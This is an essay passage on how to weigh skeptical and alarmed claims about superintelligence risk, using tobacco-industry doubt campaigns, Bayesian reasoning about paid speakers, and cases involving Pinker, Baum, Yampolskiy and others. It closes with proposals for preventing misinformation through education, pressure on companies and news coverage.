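The value judgments about superintelligence are often easier to see. Two people can agree that AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and still disagree about whether its medical and economic benefits justify the risk. If one accuses the other of manufacturing doubt, the accuser has misunderstood their disagreement.

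De Melo-Martín and Intemann are right that none of these tests would make a good rule for excluding people from a debate. Deciding how far to trust a speaker is easier, because it doesn't require excluding anyone. Evidence too weak to justify silencing a scientist can still be a good reason to check the scientist's claims.

### Why superintelligence is harder than tobacco

Ceccarelli's test works only where the experts broadly agree. The tobacco companies invented a dispute about whether smoking caused cancer, but AI researchers do disagree about the risk of extinction. A lobbyist who tells a senator that researchers are divided is telling the truth, even if an AI company is paying for the visit.

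Biddle and Leuschner's conditions don't fit superintelligence well either. Wrongly dismissing the danger could have severe consequences, but AI researchers have no established method for estimating the chance of extinction, so a skeptic's estimate can violate few standards. The harms of error also fall less on separate groups than they did with tobacco. Needless rules would hurt AI companies most, but the public would lose some benefits too. An AI that killed everyone would also kill the companies' executives.

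Miller also explains that agreement among experts is likely to reflect knowledge when they mean the same things by the same words, rely on evidence from several different methods, and come from varied backgrounds. AI researchers come from many countries and employers, but they do not all mean the same thing by "catastrophe", and most of their estimates are guesses. Even if a large majority of them gave the same estimate, their agreement would be much weaker evidence than the agreement about smoking.

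Invented agreement can mislead people too. Elliott describes "manufactured consensus", the practice of claiming that scientists agree when reasonable people still dissent. Some commentators think journalists did this when they prematurely reported a scientific consensus on the origins of COVID-19. Either side of the AI debate could make the same mistake.

Ceccarelli's test is still useful for narrower claims. If a company told lawmakers that experts were divided over whether anyone was trying to build AGI, it would be inventing a dispute, because the leading companies openly say they are trying to build it.

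### Five checks, in order

A listener can apply the parts of these tests that hold up in sequence, ideally starting with the claim, because suspicion of the speaker can distort how people hear it.

1. **What exactly is the speaker claiming?** "Superintelligence is impossible", "it won't arrive by 2030" and "people who fear it are fools" need different evidence, and the last is not about superintelligence at all. Many disputes turn out to be about values or about which laws to pass.
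2. **Does the claim contradict a settled fact?** If it does, the speaker is wrong, whatever the motive. If experts disagree about it, the claim alone cannot show that anyone is manufacturing doubt.
3. **Who paid, and did the speaker say so?** Payment is common and often harmless. Miller notes that even Oreskes accepts that industry-funded science can be valuable if researchers disclose their conflicts of interest and keep questioning one another's work. Hiding a payment is worse than accepting one, because it prevents the audience from allowing for it.
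4. **Does the speaker answer objections?** Busy people ignore many critics, so silence proves little. It is more telling when someone keeps repeating a claim after a critic has shown it to be false.
5. **Do the speaker's private and public statements match?** A mismatch is the best evidence of deceit, as Exxon's papers showed, but outsiders seldom see private statements. They also need to compare the dates, in case the speaker changed their mind.

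No score across the five proves there is a campaign, and a mistaken public accusation can hurt an honest skeptic. But someone can decide not to rely on a speaker's word without accusing the speaker of anything.

### How much a payment should count

Suppose a listener thinks the risk from superintelligence is equally likely to be low or high, and then hears a speaker dismiss the danger. The listener should ask how likely the speaker was to say this in each case.

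To take invented numbers, a paid speaker might voice doubt with probability 0.95 if the risk is low and 0.90 if it is high. An independent speaker might do so with probability 0.80 if it is low and 0.30 if it is high. When the two possibilities start out equally likely, Bayes' theorem gives:

chance that the risk is low = (chance of doubt if low) ÷ (chance of doubt if low + chance of doubt if high)

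For the paid speaker, this is 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90), or 51%. For the independent speaker, it is 0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.30), or 73%. The independent speaker's doubt is much stronger evidence that the risk is low, because that speaker would probably have kept quiet or given a warning if the risk were high.

The paid speaker's doubt still moves the listener slightly towards thinking the risk is low, because a conflict of interest weakens testimony without refuting it. The fact that a company paid for a reassuring speech does not prove that AI is dangerous, since a company that faces expensive rules has a reason to pay whether or not the danger is real.

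A paid speaker is more informative when they don't give the expected reassurance. With the same numbers, this would happen with probability 0.05 if the risk were low and 0.10 if it were high, so the chance that the risk is high would rise from 50% to 67%. For the same reason, a tobacco company chemist who reports carcinogens in the company's cigarettes is more persuasive than a tobacco executive who denies them.

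In practice, nobody knows these probabilities, but a listener can roughly estimate them by checking whether the speaker has ever said anything unwelcome to their funders. The calculation also covers only how much weight to give the speaker's word. If a paid engineer points out a flaw in an experiment, the listener can examine the experiment instead of trusting the engineer.

### An undisclosed paid post

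Some posts that Model Republic traced to the marketing firm Urban Legend shared articles attacking "AI doomers" without mentioning payment. If such a post only insults worried people, it doesn't contradict any settled fact about AI.

The main problem is the lack of disclosure, since somebody probably paid for the post and followers could not have known. Checking whether someone answers objections is less useful here, because an influencer who shares an article may know little about the subject. Any objection should go to the article's author. No private messages have been made public, so nobody can say whether the influencers believed what they shared.

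A reader should treat the post as an advertisement and judge the article separately. Counting the posts is also a mistake. More than 80 influencers took part in the AI campaigns, and if 80 of them dismissed the danger, they would seem to have reached the same conclusion independently. Under the invented numbers for a paid speaker, a reader who believed that would become 99% sure that the risk was low. If one client paid them all, the posts after the first add almost no information, and the reader should stay close to 51%.

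### Trump's "hoax" posts

Trump claimed both that AI will not take over the world and that the fear of it is a hoax. No settled fact contradicts the first claim, but the public record contradicts the second, which is about people's honesty. Amodei, for example, was discussing the danger years before he had a company to promote.

*Public Debate, Scientific Skepticism and Science Denial* argues that researchers can recognize denial by its form, whatever fact is being denied. One common sign is talk of conspiracies, as when a US senator called climate change a hoax. Trump's posts fit that pattern closely. But denial requires an established fact, and the chance of an AI takeover is not one. Calling AI risk a hoax is therefore a sign of a bad argument, but it doesn't show that the risk is high.

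Nobody has produced evidence that anyone paid Trump for the posts. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he responded to industry leaders who had warned of the danger by asking when business leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He meant this as criticism of their business sense, but it is awkward for his claim that the risks are a hoax, because Scott Alexander uses much the same point to argue that the leaders did not make the danger up.

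He also said that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. This seems to conflict with the idea that AI needs no guardrail except a strong president, but he could reply that he was acting as that guardrail. A person can also fear misuse of AI without fearing an AI takeover.

Basu lists other things that Trump has called hoaxes, including his impeachments, the Epstein files and the rising cost of living. Trump uses the word so often that he would probably have used it about AI whether the danger was large or small. Nobody had to pay him, but in that respect he resembles the paid speaker in the example.

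### Cal Newport's essay

Newport argues that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build superintelligence, which is a narrower claim than the title of his essay suggests. He does not argue that AI is harmless. Other computer scientists share his doubts, and his claim doesn't contradict any settled finding.

He published the essay under his own name on his own website, and there is no public evidence that an AI company paid him. He benefits from attention as an author, but so does anyone who writes a frightening book about AI. He also wants someone to intervene against careless AI experiments, and an industry campaign against regulation would be unlikely to pay for that message. No private material has emerged that contradicts the essay.

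Newport is weakest when he answers objections. He dismisses the most important one, that AI systems might design their own successors, as an old "trope". The idea's age doesn't make it wrong, and AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones. Readers have good reason to treat Newport as independent, but self-improvement is the best point on which to challenge him.

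## Deciding whether to accuse: the cost to honest skeptics

A listener who doubts that a speaker is independent can quietly give the speaker's word less weight. Voicing that doubt in public is a bigger step, because the speaker may be sincere. The main objection to comparing skeptics of superintelligence with tobacco apologists is that the comparison delegitimizes honest scientific disagreement. Critics say it encourages people to judge arguments by who makes them and treats the danger of superintelligence as if it were as well established as the danger of smoking. They also say that it discourages scientists from speaking, pushes people into hostile camps, and can be used by anyone against anyone else.

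Steven Pinker is a good test case, because he made a plain factual error and his critics then speculated about his motives.

### Steven Pinker's missing AGI projects

In *We're told to fear robots*, an article he adapted for Popular Science from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody was trying to build an AGI. He complained that hype had misled people into thinking AGI was imminent, and he called the concept "barely coherent" and any attempt to build it "commercially dubious". In his second 2018 paper for GCRI, Baum replied that AGI had a journal and a professional society, that Google had bought DeepMind for £400 million, and that DeepMind and OpenAI both said they were working on AGI.

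That reply fully corrects the error without mentioning Pinker's motives. But Baum had also speculated about those motives. Earlier in 2018, he wrote that Pinker resembled some well-known political skeptics, senior scholars who use their prominence to spread doubts about a subject outside their field. He admitted that his suspicion about Pinker's story of progress was undocumented.

Baum was less cautious in the second paper. He suggested that people who warn the public about a false claim might also explain why others make it, again using Pinker's story of progress as the example. He also thought it might be productive to spread a message such as "Steven Pinker is unenlightened about AI".

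The speculation added nothing to the correction. A more ordinary explanation for the mistake is that a psychologist who considers AGI an incoherent idea has little reason to look up who is working on it. The slogan is worse than the speculation because it applies to much more than the mistake. Pinker also argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that people clever enough to design an all-powerful AI would not be foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. Neither claim depends on how many AGI projects existed in 2018. Critics have answers to both, but a reader who accepted the slogan could dismiss Pinker's arguments without hearing those answers.

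Pinker's article also named Baum's institute among those that "techno-philanthropists have bankrolled" to discover new threats to humanity. A suspicious reader could therefore say that Baum was defending his funding, just as Baum said that Pinker was defending his book. Neither suspicion affects the factual question, because DeepMind and OpenAI existed regardless of who pointed them out.

Baum relied partly on *A detailed critique of one section* (Torres, 2018), in which Torres accused Pinker of misquoting sources and cherry-picking data in his chapter on existential threats. For example, Pinker had quoted the writer Eric Zencey on the seductiveness of apocalyptic thinking, although Zencey believed that an apocalypse was approaching. Pinker answered that the quotation was accurate and that he had not claimed Zencey as an ally. Readers can check charges like these by looking up the passage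 and deciding whether the answer is good enough.

In a later article for Salon, however, Torres urged readers to look for more errors in the book, including some that Pinker had "perhaps intentionally concealed". The biologist Jerry Coyne objected to this in Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), writing that the article's last paragraph alone showed that Torres cared about something other than accuracy. The accusation of dishonesty had given Coyne a reason to dismiss the rest of the article.

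Coyne also published an email in which Pinker called the word "denialism" a "rhetorical trick" for borrowing the force of "climate denialism". Pinker questioned Torres's motives in return, writing that Torres was trying to make a career of warning about AI and that *Enlightenment Now* threatened it. He did thank Torres for pointing out a slight error in the name of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which he fixed in the next printing.

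### What the comparison with tobacco takes for granted

Pinker also wrote in his email that climate change is real and climate scientists agree about it, whereas the threat from AI is "completely hypothetical". He overstated his case by adding that most AI researchers dismissed the threat, which is hard to reconcile with Grace's later surveys. But he was right that the evidence is different, and calling a skeptic of superintelligence a "denier" implies that somebody already knows whether the threat is real.

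This complaint is much weaker when the comparison is about methods. A company that secretly pays people to praise its product is copying an old tactic whether the product is deadly or harmless. Most of Baum's comparisons were about methods. But people who hear "tobacco" are likely to think of lung cancer, so an accuser should say exactly which tactic the company copied.

The complaint about judging arguments by their source applies to Baum's remark that Pinker resembled earlier political skeptics. Pinker's status as an eminent outsider is a reason to check what he says about computer science, but it is not evidence of a political purpose, because eminent outsiders have also warned about superintelligence.

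### Yampolskiy's campaign against skepticism

Yampolskiy's 2021 paper *AI Risk Skepticism*, written before his survey with Ambartsoumean, shows where the comparison can lead when an author considers the danger settled. He calls the legitimacy of the risk from uncontrolled AI "undeniable" and thinks it is hard for an intelligent person to study the best literature and remain unconvinced.

Yampolskiy's word "undeniable" is easier to defend than it may seem, because he defines AI risk to include harm from existing software, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. He also argues that somebody could build a malevolent AI on purpose, however well other developers behave. These are good reasons to accept that AI can be dangerous, but they do not show that superintelligence is possible or that it would kill everyone. Yampolskiy partly concedes this when he says that "denialism" is the right word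 for rejecting the risks of existing systems, while doubts about future superintelligent ones are better called skepticism because the evidence is weaker.

His definition of denial follows the usual definition of climate change denial, with "the scientific consensus on AI risk" in place of the consensus on the climate. But he mainly means a consensus among AI safety researchers, many of whom chose the field because they were already worried. When skeptics say that most AI researchers are unconcerned, he replies that they have misrepresented those researchers, and that scientists cannot vote on facts anyway. The second reply is sound, but it applies equally to agreement among safety researchers.

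Yampolskiy also gives little weight to doubts from commentators outside AI, including psychologists, and from most AI researchers, whom he discounts because they do not specialize in safety. That leaves almost nobody whose doubts would count. Yet he endorses advice to cite Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, a physicist and a businessman, when introducing the public to the danger.

Yampolskiy differs from Baum most in what he wants to reduce. Baum proposed countermeasures against misinformation, including reputational penalties and legal requirements. Yampolskiy writes that they "would also apply to reducing AI Risk skepticism". A false statement about DeepMind should be corrected, but someone who doubts that superintelligence would be dangerous should be given an argument, and may turn out to be right.

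Baum says he strives to be "largely neutral" on which claims are true, and that extra caution is needed before calling any claim about superintelligence misinformation. He points out that people who fear a catastrophe may also have motives for their beliefs, and he recommends acknowledging the concerns of both sides before challenging them. He isn't entirely neutral, since the slogan about Pinker clearly takes a side. But his methods would work equally well against a false alarm, whereas Yampolskiy's are meant to make people more worried.

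Yampolskiy is fair to the skeptics in some respects. He calls them "very smart, ethical human beings", credits earlier ones with restraining overconfident predictions about AI, and admits that he would benefit if his own field flourished. Because both camps are biased, he suggests that juries of scientists from other fields could evaluate the evidence. This is a good idea, but it would mean listening to the outsiders whose opinions he discounts elsewhere.

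### Labels and camps

People who worry about AI have received at least as many insults as they have given. Yampolskiy collected dozens from skeptics' writings, including "fearmongers", "luddite" and "AI weenies". By 2026 the usual words were "doomer" and "psyop". Lehmann (2026) used "doomer" in the headline of a serious interview, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* called the danger of extinction a story "imposed by the AI industry itself", which turns suspicion of corporate motives against people who give warnings. An accusation that both sides can make this easily is very weak evidence about who is right.

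There is little evidence on whether labels harden opinion, and for the word "denier" it is mostly anecdotal. The closest research is on the warnings Twitter attached to Donald Trump's posts about the 2020 election. *When Twitter fact-checks Trump's tweets, it polarizes Americans even more* (Kreps, Kriner and Christenson, 2020) found that these warnings widened the divide between Americans. But a social network labeling a president's posts after a bitter election is very different from one scholar criticizing another, so the finding is only a reason for caution.

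Pinker's quarrel with Scott Alexander shows how labels can sour a debate even between people who admire each other. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* describes a friendly email exchange in 2022, in which Pinker was more impressed by the blunders of the language model GPT-3 and Alexander by its abilities. In September 2026 Alexander complained that Pinker had called people worried about AI "paranoid and preposterous", and he challenged Pinker to a public debate. He also accused Pinker of making or promoting personal attacks, such as the claim that people fear AI only because they are male.

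In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker declined the debate, apologized for any unintended offense and denied having called Alexander names. He stood by "preposterous" because the word described ideas, not people. The distinction is fair, but Pinker has not always observed it. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he attributed a "bad epistemic habit" to the whole community of people who worry about AI.

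Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and joked that he had proposed a debate only because California law forbids duels. He had given better advice years earlier, in a passage included on the quotation page *Steven Pinker*, when he told readers to stop asking whether they still "respect" Pinker and simply evaluate his arguments.

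When the two men did that, the exchange improved. Alexander recalled that in 2022 Pinker had not expected larger language models to overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two, which GPT-4 then did easily. Pinker (2026) answered at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, beginning with *AI 2027*, a forecast Alexander co-wrote in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Readers can compare both men's predictions with events, whatever they think of either man's honor. The insults did not end the discussion, and the challenge prompted two long essays that might not otherwise exist.

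### Who goes quiet

Pinker is one of the most famous academics in the world, so his willingness to keep arguing is weak evidence of what a graduate student would do. A young researcher who saw critics compare Pinker to a climate denier might decide not to publish a doubt about superintelligence. Nobody can count the articles people decide not to write, so this complaint is hard to test.

The pressure can come from the other side too. After Yampolskiy and a colleague published a paper on how someone might create a malevolent AI, senior researchers contacted them with concerns about how it might affect AI funding. The researchers may have meant this as friendly advice, but it might have led a more timid author to choose another subject.

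An accuser hurts more honest people when paid skeptics are rare. Suppose that 1,000 people publicly dismiss the danger and 50 of them are secretly working for a campaign. A critic who accuses everyone with a plausible motive might catch 40 of the 50. But if a fifth of the 950 honest skeptics also had such a motive, the critic would accuse 190 of them too, and only 40 of the 230 accusations, or 17%, would be correct.

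A critic who waited for payment records might correctly accuse only 15 of the 50 paid skeptics and wrongly accuse one honest person. Of those 16 accusations, 94% would be correct, though the other 35 paid skeptics would go unaccused. These numbers are invented, but when honest skeptics greatly outnumber paid ones, even a critic who guesses motives fairly well will mostly accuse honest people.

### Making false statements costly

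Baum proposed reputational costs because correcting false beliefs is so difficult. If prominent people will not change their minds, he wrote, "they can at least be punished for getting it wrong". He thought this might work especially well in the superintelligence debate, where many participants are scholars with reputations to protect.

He took the idea from the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who studied two American debates about health care. In the 1990s the commentator Betsy McCaughey spread the false claim that President Clinton's plan would stop people from keeping their doctors. Nyhan also identified her as the source of the later claim that President Obama's plan would create "death panels" to deny care to the elderly. Her work in the 1990s helped win a National Magazine Award, but she faced heavy criticism for the later claim. Nyhan concluded that critics should create bad publicity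 for people who spread such claims and press the media to stop covering those who repeatedly mislead the public.

Baum thinks the criticism probably limited the spread of McCaughey's later claims. It did not stop the death panel myth, since Nyhan wrote his article to explain why it "wouldn't die". Her record is also very different from Pinker's, because she was at the center of two major falsehoods over more than a decade, whereas his sentence about AGI was a single error, which he qualified with "as far as I know".

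In *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, Nyhan and Reifler (2014) tested whether a threat to politicians' reputations would make them more careful. Before the November 2012 election, they randomly divided 1,169 state legislators into three groups. The legislators served in nine US states where PolitiFact, which rates the accuracy of politicians' statements, had a local partner.

One group of legislators received three letters between August and October. The letters reminded them that PolitiFact was operating in their state, warned that a bad rating could damage their reputations and chances of re-election, and included examples of statements that had earned its worst rating, "pants on fire". The second group received letters saying only that researchers were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements. This was to test whether knowing that someone was watching was enough to change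 their behavior. The third group received no letters.

Nyhan and Reifler then counted the legislators who got a PolitiFact rating of "half true" or worse, or whose accuracy someone questioned in the media. They found 5 among those who had received the warnings (1.3%) and 22 in the other two groups combined (2.8%). The warned legislators did not receive less news coverage or put less on their websites, so the letters do not seem to have silenced them. But these legislators may have avoided claims specific enough to check.

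The result is encouraging but fragile. At the rate in the other groups, about 11 of the roughly 390 warned legislators would have had their accuracy questioned, about six more than actually did. Nyhan and Reifler used a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement, and got a p-value of 0.028. A two-sided test would have given about 0.056, just missing the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference in PolitiFact ratings alone, with 4 bad ones against 14, was not significant even on the one-sided test.

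The experiment measured how often someone publicly questioned the warned legislators' accuracy, which is only a rough guide to how often they said something false. Baum nonetheless reported that these legislators were less likely to make false statements.

Later evidence is weaker. In a similar study, researchers sent warnings to legislators and checked the accuracy of the legislators' Twitter posts around Trump's first impeachment trial. According to the abstract (University of Macau, 2023), they found only "limited evidence" that the warnings worked, even where local media had a new partnership with fact-checkers.

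Neither study supports using a slogan about Pinker. Nyhan and Reifler wrote privately to politicians of both parties about something that might happen to them, and did not accuse anyone in public. The threat was also credible because PolitiFact rates claims it can check. A fact-checker could have rated the claim that no AGI projects existed, but not the claim that superintelligence would be harmless.

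Baum warns that criticizing people who are building AI could make them less willing to listen to advice on safety, though he thinks some might become more willing. The critic may also get a reputation for negativity or for trying to restrict free speech, and professional contrarians may enjoy the attention and profit from it. He therefore recommends using reputational costs selectively. A sensible limit would be to reserve them for people who keep repeating a claim after seeing clear evidence that it is false.

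### The cost of saying nothing

Critics who never expose a campaign also harm honest skeptics. After learning that more than 80 influencers had posted a marketing firm's links about AI, some people probably became suspicious of anyone who makes similar arguments. Because Model Republic identified the posts, readers can treat those as advertising and still give an independent skeptic a fair hearing. If they knew only that some of the doubt was paid for, they might distrust all of it.

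A campaign can also use an honest scientist's words without permission. Baum suggested that skeptics who know about this danger could turn down speaking invitations from people who want to use their remarks for political ends. They can do that only if someone tells them who is running a campaign.

Critics can object to a hidden payment, a fake identity or a misleading quotation without claiming to know what anyone believes. How much they can fairly allege depends on their evidence.

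| What the critic can show | What the critic can fairly say | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A statement is false | The speaker is wrong, and here is the evidence | Whether the speaker knew |
| The speaker repeated it after seeing a correction | The speaker ignored the correction | Whether the cause was stubbornness or deceit |
| Someone secretly paid the speaker | The speaker should have disclosed the payment | Whether the speaker believes the claim, and whether it is true |
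| The speaker privately said the opposite at the time | The speaker misled the public | How large the risk from superintelligence is |

Even this approach can be unfair if critics investigate only their opponents. A journalist who exposed every secret payment for reassuring videos about AI but ignored payments for frightening ones could mislead readers even if every story were true. Anyone who objects to Build American AI's anonymous accounts should also want to know who offered Sabine Hossenfelder money to frighten her viewers.

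The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus showed how to dispute a claim without attacking the person who makes it. Two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Marcus (2026) dismissed talk of imminent extinction as "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. But first he defended Coxon against people who had lied about how long he worked there or called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Marcus wrote that Coxon's roughly three years at OpenAI and Anthropic put him in a good position to report what people at those companies were thinking, though Marcus didn't believe they were right about the end of the world.

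## Keeping falsehoods about superintelligence from spreading

Even a fair correction usually reaches people after they have heard the false claim. Baum's second 2018 paper, published in the journal *Information* and reprinted in the collection *AI AND THE SINGULARITY*, therefore prioritizes preventing falsehoods over correcting them. In experiments he cites, people kept using a detail in their reasoning after accepting that it was false. He thought the proverb that an ounce of prevention is worth a pound of cure might be an understatement.

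Researchers know much less about how to prevent falsehoods than about how to correct them. Psychologists can test a correction on volunteers in a laboratory, but prevention depends on institutions and particular people, and Baum found few studies of it. He called his proposals for prevention more speculative than those for correction. He made five: educate prominent people, damage the reputations of those who spread falsehoods, put pressure on companies, draw journalists towards open questions, and use the law. Attacks on reputation can easily harm honest skeptics too.

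### Educating prominent people

A scientist, journalist or celebrity who understands a subject can pass that understanding on to a large audience. But they are hard to reach, and Baum thought it might be more productive to approach undecided ones than those already spreading falsehoods.

Baum's model was an effort to teach climate science to American television weather forecasters. Forecasters are the only scientists many viewers regularly see, but they are experts on the weather over days, not the climate over decades. He saw AI researchers in much the same position, because most work on narrow AI but people ask them about AGI.

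*Improving public understanding of climate change by supporting weathercasters* (Maibach, Cullen and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2010 survey in which only 54% of weather forecasters thought global warming was happening, while 25% thought it was not and 21% were unsure. That year, George Mason University and the nonprofit Climate Central started a program called Climate Matters with one forecaster, Jim Gandy of WLTX in Columbia, South Carolina. Over a year, he broadcast 13 short reports on what climate change meant for the area. By the end, his viewers understood the subject better than viewers of competing stations. The researchers had surveyed viewers beforehand, but people choose which station to watch, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

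Many other forecasters were interested but lacked the time, data and graphics to do the same. The program therefore sent them weekly packages of local data with graphics ready to broadcast. It recruited respected forecasters first, which made others more eager to try, and held mediation sessions for forecasters who had fallen out over climate change. *Impact of the Climate Matters Program on Public Understanding of Climate Change* (Myers, Maibach and colleagues, 2020) reports that 797 forecasters had joined by autumn 2019. Forecasters broadcast 3,535 climate stories that year, up from 69 in 2014.

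Forecasters' opinions changed too. By 2017 more than 90% accepted that the climate was changing and 80% attributed the change to people, compared with 31% in 2010. In the program's own final evaluation, *TV Weathercasters and Climate Education*, Maibach (2019) declined to credit the program with the shift in opinion, because nobody had tested its effect on forecasters' views. Although most forecasters accepted climate change by 2017, only 58% said that year that they informed their communities about it (Timm et al., 2020).

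The best evidence that viewers learn from forecasters comes from Feygina, Myers and colleagues (2020), in *Localized Climate Reporting by TV Weathercasters Enhances Public Understanding of Climate Change*. They randomly assigned 1,200 people in Chicago and Miami to watch a prominent local forecaster present either three reports on climate change or three ordinary weather reports, each lasting a minute or two. On an 11-point scale, the climate reports raised viewers' certainty that climate change was happening by 0.33 points and their feeling of understanding it by 0.58. Their belief that people were the cause rose by 0.23 points, but the increase was statistically significant in only one of two analyses. Liberals and conservatives responded about equally, so the reports did not provoke the backlash that some researchers had feared. Viewers answered right after watching, so the study doesn't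 show how long the effects lasted.

The effect looks tiny in real broadcasting. Myers and her colleagues compared 20 national surveys, covering 23,635 people, with records of how much forecasters in each area used the program's material. People's certainty that climate change was happening was about 0.05 points higher on a nine-point scale where forecasters used roughly one standard deviation more of the material. If the broadcasts had caused this, the effect should have been stronger among people who followed the forecast closely, but it wasn't. People in areas where forecasters used more of the material were also no more likely to remember a forecaster discussing global warming. The program may have had a small effect, or forecasters may have used the material more where viewers already agreed with it.

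Well-informed forecasters can also be pressured to keep quiet. Fortune (2023) reported that Chris Gloninger, a forecaster in Iowa, left television after a man sent him threatening emails and his station asked him to cut back on climate coverage. John Morales, a former Miami forecaster and a co-author of Feygina's study, said in AMS Headlines' *How Local News Can Address Climate Change* (2026) that the earlier growth in climate coverage had reversed because people feared reprisals from a hostile administration. In a July 2026 survey, only one in four Americans reported hearing about climate change in local news at least weekly. Climate coverage worldwide fell 14% in 2025, according to SPIKE Center for Sustainability Education's *Climate change media coverage fell 14% in 2025* (2026).

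A bigger weakness in the parallel with AI researchers is that they disagree about superintelligence, whereas Climate Matters taught findings that nearly all climate scientists accept. A similar program on superintelligence could teach that the leading companies are trying to build AGI, or report how researchers answered Katja Grace's surveys. If it went much beyond such facts, it would be promoting one side of a dispute.

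It is also unclear whether learning more about AI risk would change skeptical researchers' minds. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that the least worried experts in the survey knew the least about safety research, and suggested that unfamiliarity might explain some skepticism better than disagreement does. Field tested this by giving each participant one of four short passages to read. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth, a control, was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. None of them clearly changed anyone's opinion. This was a weak test of education, since participants spent only a few minutes with one text and only 87 of the 111 got past the reading. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that skeptics just haven't heard the arguments.

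Field also found that the safety researchers knew slightly less than other participants about standard machine-learning methods. A fair program would therefore teach safety researchers how current systems work and teach other AI researchers about safety.

### Putting pressure on companies

Baum expected most institutional falsehoods about superintelligence to come from the companies building AI. A company's reputation matters to its customers, investors and employees, and to the officials who might regulate it, so any of these groups can penalize the company for spreading falsehoods.

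He thought outsiders could start by showing companies that they wanted accurate statements. Even greenwashing can then do some good, because an oil company that boasts about cutting its emissions admits that emissions matter. An AI company that boasts about its safety research likewise admits that there is a danger to study, though it may win trust it hasn't earned.

Audiences can also reward companies for staying quiet. Baum describes "brownwashing", in which a company hides its environmental work from customers or investors who would dislike it. An AI company has a similar reason to say little about its safety research if it wants government contracts from a president who calls the danger of superintelligence a hoax.

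Baum considered employee pressure especially promising, because it had just worked at Google. The company had been helping the Pentagon's Project Maven use AI to analyze drone footage. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter arguing that Google should stay out of the business of war, and about a dozen later resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

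The protest succeeded because Google needed engineers who could easily find other jobs. But other contractors continued the work, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge on weapons. The dispute was also about a contract everyone knew about. Employees who want to stop their company from misleading the public first have to find out that it is doing so, and then be free to speak about it.

For years, until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize it. Daniel Kokotajlo stood to lose a lot of money by refusing to sign. OpenAI gave up enforcing the agreements that May, after the terms became public. In June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking companies not to punish staff who went public with concerns about risk after other channels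 had failed.

Since then, employees have spoken up more often. WIRED reported in December 2025 that Tom Cunningham, an economist, had left OpenAI after telling colleagues that his team was torn between doing rigorous research and advocating for the company. Several people told the magazine that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms. OpenAI disputed this. The case concerned jobs, not superintelligence, but withholding findings could prolong doubt about either. In 2026, OpenAI's staff got the company to explain its links to Leading the Future, and more than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed the July statement on pacing. Jacob Coxon also resigned from Anthropic that year.

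These episodes show that employees can make information public, though they have had less visible effect on what companies do. A researcher who resigns in protest also gives up any influence inside the company.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers from punishing employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or a responsible manager, but it covers only employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. A press officer who noticed that the company's public statements contradicted its own research would have to rely on California's older, more general law protecting employees who report lawbreaking. Neither law gives much protection to someone who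 takes company documents to a newspaper.

Such protections could still shorten the kind of delay that made the tobacco campaign so effective. The public learned what Brown & Williamson's lawyers knew in 1963 only after Merrell Williams stole the company's papers about three decades later. A safety researcher with a legal channel might report within weeks that a company's public statements contradict its internal documents, if such documents exist.

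### Steering journalists towards open questions

The tobacco companies exploited reporters' habit of giving both sides equal space. *Balance as Bias*, a 2004 study by Maxwell and Jules Boykoff, measured the same habit in climate coverage. They took a random sample of 636 news articles about global warming published between 1988 and 2002 in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. They classified each article by how much attention it gave to the view that people were contributing to the warming and how much it gave to the view that natural variation could explain it.

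About 53% of the articles gave the two views roughly equal attention. Another 35% emphasized the human contribution but also presented the other view. About 6% presented only the human contribution, and about 6% mainly presented doubts about it.

The study measured only what newspapers printed and did not test what readers believed. Its sample also begins in 1988, seven years before the IPCC announced that it could detect a human influence on the climate, so an evenly divided article was much easier to defend at the start of the period than at the end. But journalists can give up the habit of dividing articles evenly. In a 2007 follow-up, Maxwell Boykoff found that American newspapers had largely stopped doing this in their coverage of the human role in climate change by 2005 and 2006.

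A single unusual study can also mislead viewers. Media Matters' *CBS' leadership in broadcast news climate coverage is chipping away* criticizes a January 2026 news report about polar bears for featuring a study that the group, a liberal watchdog, considers an outlier. The anchor told viewers that experts still expected the bears to be in trouble in the long run, but added that "the experts have been wrong before". That is true, but it applies to every scientific finding, so it gave viewers no particular reason to doubt this prediction.

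Baum's remedy was to offer journalists better debates to cover. A debate about nuclear power or carbon taxes has two real sides and enough conflict for a good story, and it reminds the audience that the climate is warming. For superintelligence, he suggested debates about government regulation or what values an AI should have.

This advice is riskier for superintelligence than for climate change. A debate about what values to give a superintelligence assumes that somebody will build one and that its designers will be able to choose its values, and experts dispute both. An editor who followed the advice too eagerly would leave out Yann LeCun and Cal Newport, and audiences would wrongly conclude that only the details remained to be settled. That would manufacture a consensus, and it would also discredit the journalists if the skeptics turned out to be right.

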